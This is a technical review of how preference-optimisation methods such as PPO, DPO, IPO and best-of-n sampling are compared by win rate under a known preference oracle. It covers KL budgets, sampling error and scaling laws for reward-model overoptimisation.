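# Comparing preference-optimisation methods by win rate under a known preference oracle

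## Preference oracles, win rates and training budgets

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which a model learns from judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers rely on comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers they prefer even when they could not write a better one or give either a numerical score. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many alternatives now exist, which raises the question of which method makes the best use of the same preferences.

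Finished models are poor evidence for comparing preference-optimisation methods, since they differ in much more than the method. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) judges that the choice among the many direct methods matters far less than the starting model and the data. An experiment on methods therefore has to use the same starting model and data for each method, and it needs a measure of success. Many researchers replace the human raters with a preference oracle, a known model or rule that they can query at will and treat as the truth within the experiment. The oracle labels the training pairs and, after training, compares the methods' responses. A method's win rate against another is the share of comparisons in which the oracle prefers its response.

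### Why a known oracle replaces human raters

Researchers usually use a preference oracle in place of human annotators because it costs less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to trace how performance changes over the course of optimisation. This requires measuring small effects at many points, and a good estimate of even one preference probability needs many labels. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used simulated annotators that cost $6 per 1,000 labels, about a fiftieth of the cost of human annotation.

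An oracle's scores are also repeatable, unlike those of a crowd of raters. A frozen reward model will give the same response the same score next year and in another laboratory.

For comparing methods, though, the larger gain from a known oracle is that the target becomes measurable. With human labels, researchers see only a sample of people's choices, not the function behind them. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of experiment. In one test, their models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier decided which continuation was more positive. Since the classifier defined the true preferences, they could plot exactly how much true reward each method earned. In their summarisation and dialogue tests, the preferences came from people and the true reward was unknown, so they used GPT-4 as a substitute judge and ran a separate human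 study to justify that choice. Only the sentiment test is strictly an oracle experiment, because the same classifier labelled the preferences and scored the results.

Oracles come in several forms. The simplest is an exact table. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, used this one for four possible responses:

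| | Against response 1 | Against response 2 | Against response 3 | Against response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% |
| Response 2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Response 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Response 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that response *i* beats response *j*. Response 1 nearly always beats response 2, response 2 usually beats response 3, and response 3 usually beats response 1, so these three preferences form a cycle. Response 4 beats each of the others three times in four. A researcher can calculate every quantity of interest exactly from a table like this, but nobody can write one for all the paragraphs a language model might produce.

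For real text, many experiments use a frozen scalar reward model, which maps a prompt and a single response to a number. Gao and colleagues used one and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. Because a scalar score puts all responses in one order, it cannot represent cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A frozen pairwise model can represent them because it reads both responses together and returns the probability that one is preferred. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained a pairwise model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel four public preference datasets.

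Simulated annotators are general-purpose language models prompted to act as raters. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, against 66% agreement between humans. They still thought it too consistent to stand in for a group of human raters, because methods trained on its labels behaved differently from methods trained on human ones. So they built 13 annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They left the flips out for evaluation, which doesn't affect the ranking because a 25% flip rate turns a true probability of $p$ into $0.25+0.5p$. This shrinks 60% to 55%, for example, but keeps probabilities in the same order.

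The last kind of oracle uses a program to mark responses right or wrong, which is possible when a problem has a correct solution. Lambert calls this kind of signal verifiable rewards. The checker becomes a preference oracle if it assigns probability 1 to a correct response over an incorrect one, and ½ when both are right or both are wrong. It does not account for style, which is a strength or a gap depending on the experiment's purpose.

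### The oracle as a probability

All of these fit one definition. A preference oracle is a function

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x),$$

the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ for prompt $x$. The two orders must add up to one, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)+P(y' \succ y \mid x)=1$, and a response against itself gets ½. (A learned pairwise model does not satisfy this automatically; querying it in both orders and averaging fixes the problem.) Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues read the human version as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. On that reading a value of 0.7 need not mean that anyone is in doubt. It may mean that 30% of people firmly disagree.

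A scalar reward model becomes an oracle of this form through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The formula also requires more than a consistent ranking. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example: if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. This is because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5), and odds of 3.5 to 1 are 77.8%. Real preferences need not obey this rule, and those in the four-response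 table above break it.

### Win rate

A *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the chance that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The win rate of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$ averages the oracle's verdict over prompts and over the responses that both policies give:

$$W(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

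A win rate of 60% means that the oracle prefers one policy's responses to a rival policy's 60% of the time. The oracle only judges responses, so the win rate compares the two policies with each other, not with the oracle. For a single prompt and a known preference table $P$, the win rate is $\pi^{\top}P\pi'$, where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the vectors of the two policies' response probabilities. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses this form. A policy that always gives response 4 in the table, playing one that picks among all four uniformly at random, has a win rate of (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/4, or 68.75%.

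Zhang and Ranganath argue for preferring this measure to others. They require an evaluation to rise whenever the oracle's probability rises, given a single prompt and one fixed response on each side. They also require it to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, so that a response the policy almost never gives hardly counts. They prove that only the average of some increasing function of $P$ meets both requirements, and the ordinary win rate is the simplest case. The experimenter must still choose which prompts to use and which rival to compare against.

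The ranking of two methods can depend on the rival they are compared against. Suppose one method has learned to give response 1 from the table and another has learned to give response 4. Against a rival that always gives response 2, the first method wins 99% of the time and the second wins 75%. Against a rival that always gives response 3, the first wins 25% and the second wins 75%, so the ranking reverses. Under a Bradley–Terry oracle this reversal cannot happen between single responses, because the response with the higher reward has a higher win rate against every rival.

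Experiments differ in how they choose the opponent. Dubois and colleagues measured every method against Davinci003, an OpenAI model about as strong as theirs. Tang and colleagues used a policy they had trained directly on the oracle's verdicts. The methods under test did not have this advantage, so a good policy may still score below 50% in their study. Zhou and colleagues compared the trained policies with one another, which suits a search for a Nash equilibrium policy, defined as one that scores at least 50% against any opponent.

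### The methods under comparison

Nearly all the methods start from the same place, a supervised fine-tuned model called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and nearly all penalise the trained policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

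To estimate the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy, researchers sample responses from the trained policy and average the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that dropped half of the reference policy's responses, by probability, and kept the rest in the same proportions would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

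Standard RLHF has two steps. A reward model $r_\phi$ learns from labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula turned into a loss: it falls as the model scores winners further above losers. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

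where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, in deliberately small steps. In an oracle experiment $r_\phi$ is a *proxy model*. It has seen a limited number of the oracle's labels and will be wrong in places, and a policy that optimises it too hard ends up with a lower score from the oracle, the effect known as overoptimisation.

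Best-of-*n* sampling uses the same proxy without training the policy. It draws *n* responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues calculate its divergence from the reference policy as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and only 5.9 for 1,000. The method uses more compute at inference, since every new prompt needs *n* responses.

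Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, the formula has two parts, each multiplied by $\beta$: the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimal policy makes the response than the reference policy does, and $\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains depends on a single quantity, the margin

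$$h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,h_\pi)\big].$$

Each logarithm in the margin measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response relative to the reference policy. Both are zero at the start. Each gradient step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The step's weight, $\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$, is ½ at the start, near 1 for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong, and near 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Lambert points out that both probabilities can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms.

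Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the proposal of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, answers a weakness in that loss. The DPO loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows, without limit. If every label for a pair agrees, the optimum gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, and the tie to the reference policy has stopped working. Agreement of that kind is common in small datasets. When the true probability is 0.8, three independent labels will be unanimous for the better response 51% of the time. IPO starts instead from the win rate against a fixed policy $\mu$, minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, and arrives at a squared loss with a finite target:

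$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\pi-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The IPO loss rises again once the margin passes $1/(2\tau)$. The paper's simplest example has two responses, one always preferred, and a reference policy that gives each 50%. DPO moves all probability to the preferred response, whereas IPO gives it $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% for $\tau=1$ and 99.3% for $\tau=0.1$, so $\tau$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

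Papers use $\beta$ and $\tau$ interchangeably for the same parameter, but they scale the IPO target differently. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the $1/(2\tau)$ given here. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses a loss whose target works out to $1/\beta$, which is twice as large for the same parameter value. "IPO with 0.1" may therefore describe two different experiments.

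### Online and offline training

Preference-optimisation methods differ in where their pairs come from. An offline method learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. An online method samples responses from the policy as it trains, so the data change with the policy. PPO is online by design and DPO began as an offline method, but some losses can be used either way. Tang and colleagues ran IPO both online and offline, changing only the source of the responses.

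Online training needs preference labels for new responses. An experimenter can get these labels from the oracle or from a proxy model fitted to the original labels. Tang and colleagues used a proxy, so their online and offline runs drew on the same set of oracle labels. If the online runs had queried the oracle directly, any advantage over the offline runs might have come simply from having more information about the oracle.

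### What an experiment can hold equal

A claim that one method beats another on the same budget depends on what the experimenters counted.

| Budget | What it counts | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Passes over the prompts or pairs | Oracle queries, responses generated, compute |
| Optimiser steps | Updates to the policy's weights | Batch size and the work behind each update |
| Labels | Distinct pairs with an oracle verdict | How often a method reuses them, and whether it also trains a proxy |
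| Oracle queries | Every call to the oracle during training | Number of updates, responses generated |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations or processor hours | Labels used, efficiency of the code |
| KL divergence | Distance from the reference policy when scored | Everything spent on getting there |

Two methods can train for the same number of epochs and optimiser steps but use different numbers of oracle queries and different amounts of compute. Suppose, for example, that each method trains on 10,000 prompts for three epochs, with 100 prompts per update, and so makes 300 updates. Offline DPO generates two responses per prompt once, queries the oracle 10,000 times and uses each label three times. Online DPO generates a new pair for each prompt in every epoch, so it makes 30,000 queries and generates 60,000 responses instead of 20,000. If generating a response takes about as much compute as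 training on it once, the online run uses 120,000 units of compute and the offline run 80,000, excluding the oracle's own compute. If the online method wins, the reason could be fresher responses or simply more labels. Stopping it at 10,000 queries would equalise the number of labels, but it would then get only 100 updates to the offline method's 300.

Researchers disagree most openly about using KL divergence as the budget. Tang and colleagues chose it over compute because it measures in one unit how far any method has moved from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different optimisation methods. Changes unrelated to reward can increase divergence without improving the policy, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little divergence. The objection is strongest for methods as different as PPO and best-of-*n*. It is weaker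 when the loss stays the same and only the source of the responses changes, as in Tang and colleagues' comparison, though even then equal divergence does not mean equal effort.

Experiments also rarely match the methods' tuning budgets explicitly. In the sentiment test, Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO four target divergences and DPO four values of $\beta$, and compared the whole curves of reward against divergence. Comparing a well-tuned method with another at its default settings would partly measure the difference in tuning.

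### How precise a win rate is

Nobody can average over every possible response, so experimenters sample, and the result has an error. Suppose that two policies each answer 100 prompts ten times, that the oracle gives a yes/no verdict on ten pairs per prompt, and that one policy wins 540 of the 1,000 verdicts. Its win rate is 54%. With $m$ prompts, $k$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on the same prompt, the standard error is

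$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)}.$$

If the verdicts are all independent, $\rho=0$ and the error is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from about 51% to 57%, and the lead looks real. If the ten verdicts on each prompt are identical, perhaps because one policy is better at that kind of question, the 1,000 verdicts carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The error is then 5 points, and the interval of 44% to 64% is compatible with a clear loss. Real data lie somewhere between. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the error to 2.6 points, which is enough to bring 50% back inside the interval. One can avoid estimating $\rho$ by averaging the ten verdicts for each prompt and computing the error from the 100 averages. Adding prompts reduces the error more than adding responses per prompt.

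An oracle that returns probabilities gives a smaller error than one that returns yes/no verdicts, because it removes the randomness in each verdict. Suppose it gives one policy a 70% chance of winning on half the prompts and 30% on the rest. These probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 50 for yes/no verdicts. For the same 1,000 pairs, the error falls to 0.6 points if the pairs are independent and to 2 points if the probability is the same for every pair on a prompt. There is no gain if every probability is 0 or 1.

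By the same formula, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points with one yes/no verdict on each of the 805 instructions in Dubois and colleagues' evaluation set, and about 1.1 points with one on each of Tang and colleagues' 2,048 prompts. Differences of a point or two between methods could therefore be due to chance. These errors also apply only to two fixed policies. Retraining a method with a different random seed produces another policy with its own win rate, and adding prompts does not measure that variation.

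## Gold reward models: how gains depend on divergence and amount of data

Overoptimisation complicates any comparison of methods, because the policy that is better at one stage of training can be worse later. Gao and colleagues designed the gold-model experiment to measure overoptimisation, and many later studies reuse their design.

The researchers worked with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A reference policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of instructions, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of its answers. Of the 100,000 pairs, the researchers used 90,000 to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and 10,000 to test them. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-*n* or PPO, recording the gold model's score throughout. They set the reference policy's average score to zero and the standard deviation of gold scores to one.

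These scores are related to win rates but are not the same. If two policies' scores on each prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a one-point lead would give a win rate of about 76%.

One riddle from the best-of-*n* runs, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how a proxy goes wrong. Among 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Among 100 samples, the proxy's top answer was about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, its top answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, but the average over many questions rises smoothly to a peak and then falls with more samples, while the proxy's average score keeps climbing.

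### The shape of the curves

Let $K$ be the KL divergence from the reference policy and $d=\sqrt{K}$. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average gain in gold score, one for each way of optimising:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas and from one proxy to another. For best-of-*n*, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gold score first rises with $d$, and $\beta$ determines how soon the rise gives out. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

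$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad K^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The score peaks at a distance of $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. The gain falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Suppose one proxy has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, and another has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$. The first peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1.0, and the second peaks at 16 nats with a gain of 1.6. At 1 nat the first has the higher gain, 0.75 against 0.70. At 4 nats the second is ahead, 1.2 against 1.0, and by 16 nats the first proxy's gain has fallen to zero. A researcher who compared them only at 1 nat would choose the proxy that does worse at 4 nats and beyond.

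The best-of-*n* formula given earlier turns these divergences into numbers of samples. Gao and colleagues took it from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and it has a short derivation. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of them that rank below a given response. For one random sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

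$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first proxy in the example therefore peaks at about 147 samples per prompt. The second would peak at about 24 million, too many to reach in practice with best-of-*n*.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely responses, best-of-*n* almost always returns the better one as *n* grows, so the true divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when the same response rarely comes up twice, as with long answers to open questions. Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-*n* cannot have a win rate above $n/(n+1)$ against the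 reference policy, which is 80% for four samples. The four samples and the opponent's single response are five draws from the same policy, and the opponent's will be the best one time in five. A proxy that ranks responses differently from the oracle will have a win rate below this maximum.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory near $d=0$, because its slope there is infinite. They tried a version with a finite slope, but it extrapolated worse.

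The initial rise with the square root of KL has a mathematical explanation. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no policy at divergence $K$ can gain more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2K}$ if the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. At a given divergence, this limit depends only on how the reference policy's responses score, so a better algorithm cannot beat it.

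Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 0.75 points of gold score on average, so the average gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

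Larger proxies did better, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, and only $\beta$ had to vary. Enlarging the policy had less effect on the shape of the curve. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

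Adding a KL penalty to PPO made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. Under those conditions, two PPO runs with different penalties would differ in gold score mainly because they had stopped at different divergences. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

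### Why equal divergence is not equal optimisation

Both formulas use $d$, but comparing the two methods at equal divergence can mislead because they move away from the reference policy in different ways. Best-of-*n* only chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In OpenAI's experiments, PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-*n*, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it.

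Because of this difference, Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL. Gao and Hilton had been less cautious a few months earlier in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), where they described KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done".

That description has a problem when the methods differ. Suppose the reference policy uses a certain greeting in one of every thousand responses, and training makes the policy use it every time but changes nothing else. The divergence is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the divergence of best-of-1,000 sampling. If greetings don't affect the oracle's preferences, this divergence produces no gain.

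Some evidence of the problem had already come from human judges. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-*n* and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward. Human labellers rated them about equally good, although the PPO policies were further from the starting model in KL divergence.

The ranking of best-of-*n* and PPO can reverse depending on the horizontal axis. In the OpenAI experiments, best-of-*n* was ahead of PPO at a small, equal divergence, and Beirami and colleagues' result implies that plots using the standard formula understate this lead, if anything. But when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. Any claim that one method is better therefore needs to specify whether it compares them at a fixed divergence or by each method's best result.

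### New comparisons and repeated ones

The same experiments varied the number of labelled pairs. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising them brought little gain in gold score. Beyond that point every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. However, the larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, and Gao and colleagues noted that this conflicted with other results inside OpenAI.

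One explanation for the threshold is that a proxy needs a minimum number of training steps, whatever the data. The researchers tested this with two runs, one making four passes over 2,000 comparisons and the other making one pass over 8,000. Both runs used 8,000 training examples, counting repeats.

| Training data | Loss on test pairs | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | – |
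| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Repeating the proxy reward model's training data did not change the gold score after optimisation, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. In this range, then, the useful measure of a proxy's training data is the number of distinct labels.

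Gao and colleagues found a clean formula for the effect of the proxy's size but could not find one for the effect of the amount of data. So a developer cannot use their curves to work out how far to optimise a proxy trained on, say, 50,000 comparisons.

### One law for data and divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

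$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

Either the information in the preference labels or the distance the policy can move from its starting point limits the gain in gold reward. When one is the limit, increasing the other does not help.

They derive the law from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. An experimenter picks $M$ pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come, and the oracle labels them. A policy then chooses a suitable response, using the labels but staying within divergence $K$ of a reference policy that knows nothing about rewards. Its expected gain $\Delta$ over that reference policy satisfies

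$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is the one that Mroueh had found. A standard inequality from information theory gives, for any $t>0$,

$$t\Delta\le K+\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward of a response from the reference policy and $\mu$ its mean. For normally distributed rewards the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

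$M$ limits the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ will suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest reward among the $2pM$, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

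To prove that a policy can get near these limits, Aouad and colleagues spend the comparisons differently. They take only about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair of them, which uses about $M$ comparisons and yields a complete ranking. About $p\sqrt{2M}$ of the ranked responses suit a given prompt. The policy draws $e^K$ of these at random, or takes them all if there are fewer, and returns the one with the highest rank. Choosing the best of $e^K$ candidates costs at most $K$ nats. The gain is then at least a constant times

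$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\;\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ once both budgets are large. The result also holds when labels are unreliable. If the oracle's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers rank each response by the share of its comparisons it wins, and with enough opponents that ranking is nearly correct at the top.

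They therefore recommend setting $K$ to about $\log(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons, if $p=0.01$, then $pM=3{,}000$ and $K$ is about 8.0 nats, which corresponds to best-of-*n* with about 8,000 samples. With a tenth as many comparisons, $K$ would be 5.7 nats, or about 800 samples. The predicted gain would fall by only around 16%, because it depends on the square root of $K$.

However, the rule gives only a loose estimate of the right budget. For the same 300,000 comparisons, the construction in the proof only supports a budget of $\log(0.01\times775)$, or 2.0 nats, which is about 20 samples, so the theory is compatible with anything from best-of-20 to best-of-8,000. The value of $p$ is also a guess, since Aouad and colleagues introduce it as a stylised measure of how far labels for some prompts help with others. The rule is more useful for changing an existing budget. Doubling the labels adds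 log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the budget whatever $p$ is, so a developer who has found a good $n$ by experiment can roughly double it.

The theory also does not account for the fall in gold reward in the OpenAI curves. Its proofs assume that the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels. Optimising further against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, but only stops raising it. The law does not predict the decline, which depends on how far a trained proxy falls short of that ideal.

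### How closely the new law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their reference policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which they paired to give 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts and trained each proxy for a single pass. They then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached for any $n$ they tried, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

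They also tried a softer selection method, weighting every response in the pool in proportion to $\exp(\beta\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy score and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on high scores. This approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would find. In further runs, they replaced the exact labels with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

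For each setting, they fitted a straight line to the peak gains of ten models against each of four functions of $M$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in peak gain that the line explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-*n* | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-*n* | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
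| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-*n* | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but they are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. With the smallest proxy and exact labels, a paired test found no difference between these two (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple tests), and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. The 1.7B and 4B proxies with exact labels favour $\sqrt{\log M}$, with corrected p-values below 0.05 for both kinds of selection.

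Such close fits are expected, because the two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ rises from 6.4 to 12.6. If $\sqrt{\log M}$ is plotted against $\log M$, a straight line joining the ends of the curve stays within about 4% of the curve's total rise. The two laws would still give fairly similar predictions at 30 million comparisons. If both matched at the two ends of the present range, $\log M$ would predict a further rise of 74% of the gain so far, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ would predict 59%.

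A single pass over the data also means that labels and training steps increase together. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest proxy dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the early improvement may therefore come from training the proxy for longer, not from the information in the labels. The OpenAI test with repeated data is some evidence against this, although it used different proxies and much smaller datasets.

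The experiment also differs from the theory in two ways. In the theory, labels help only with the responses that the oracle compared, but none of the test responses in the experiment had appeared in a comparison, so every gain came from the proxy generalising. The gold scores were also not normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined, all of which had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The law could still describe the gains well under these conditions, but the proof does not explain why it would.

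Most importantly for a comparison of training methods, Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and leave that to future work. Best-of-*n* and reweighting draw on a fixed pool of responses from the reference policy. PPO used more divergence in the OpenAI experiments, which is a reason to doubt that the same value of $K$ would suit it.

### When the policy itself is trained

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-model design to policies that learn by online DPO. The oracle was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. The proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and generated their verdicts as text, some with reasoning first and others without.

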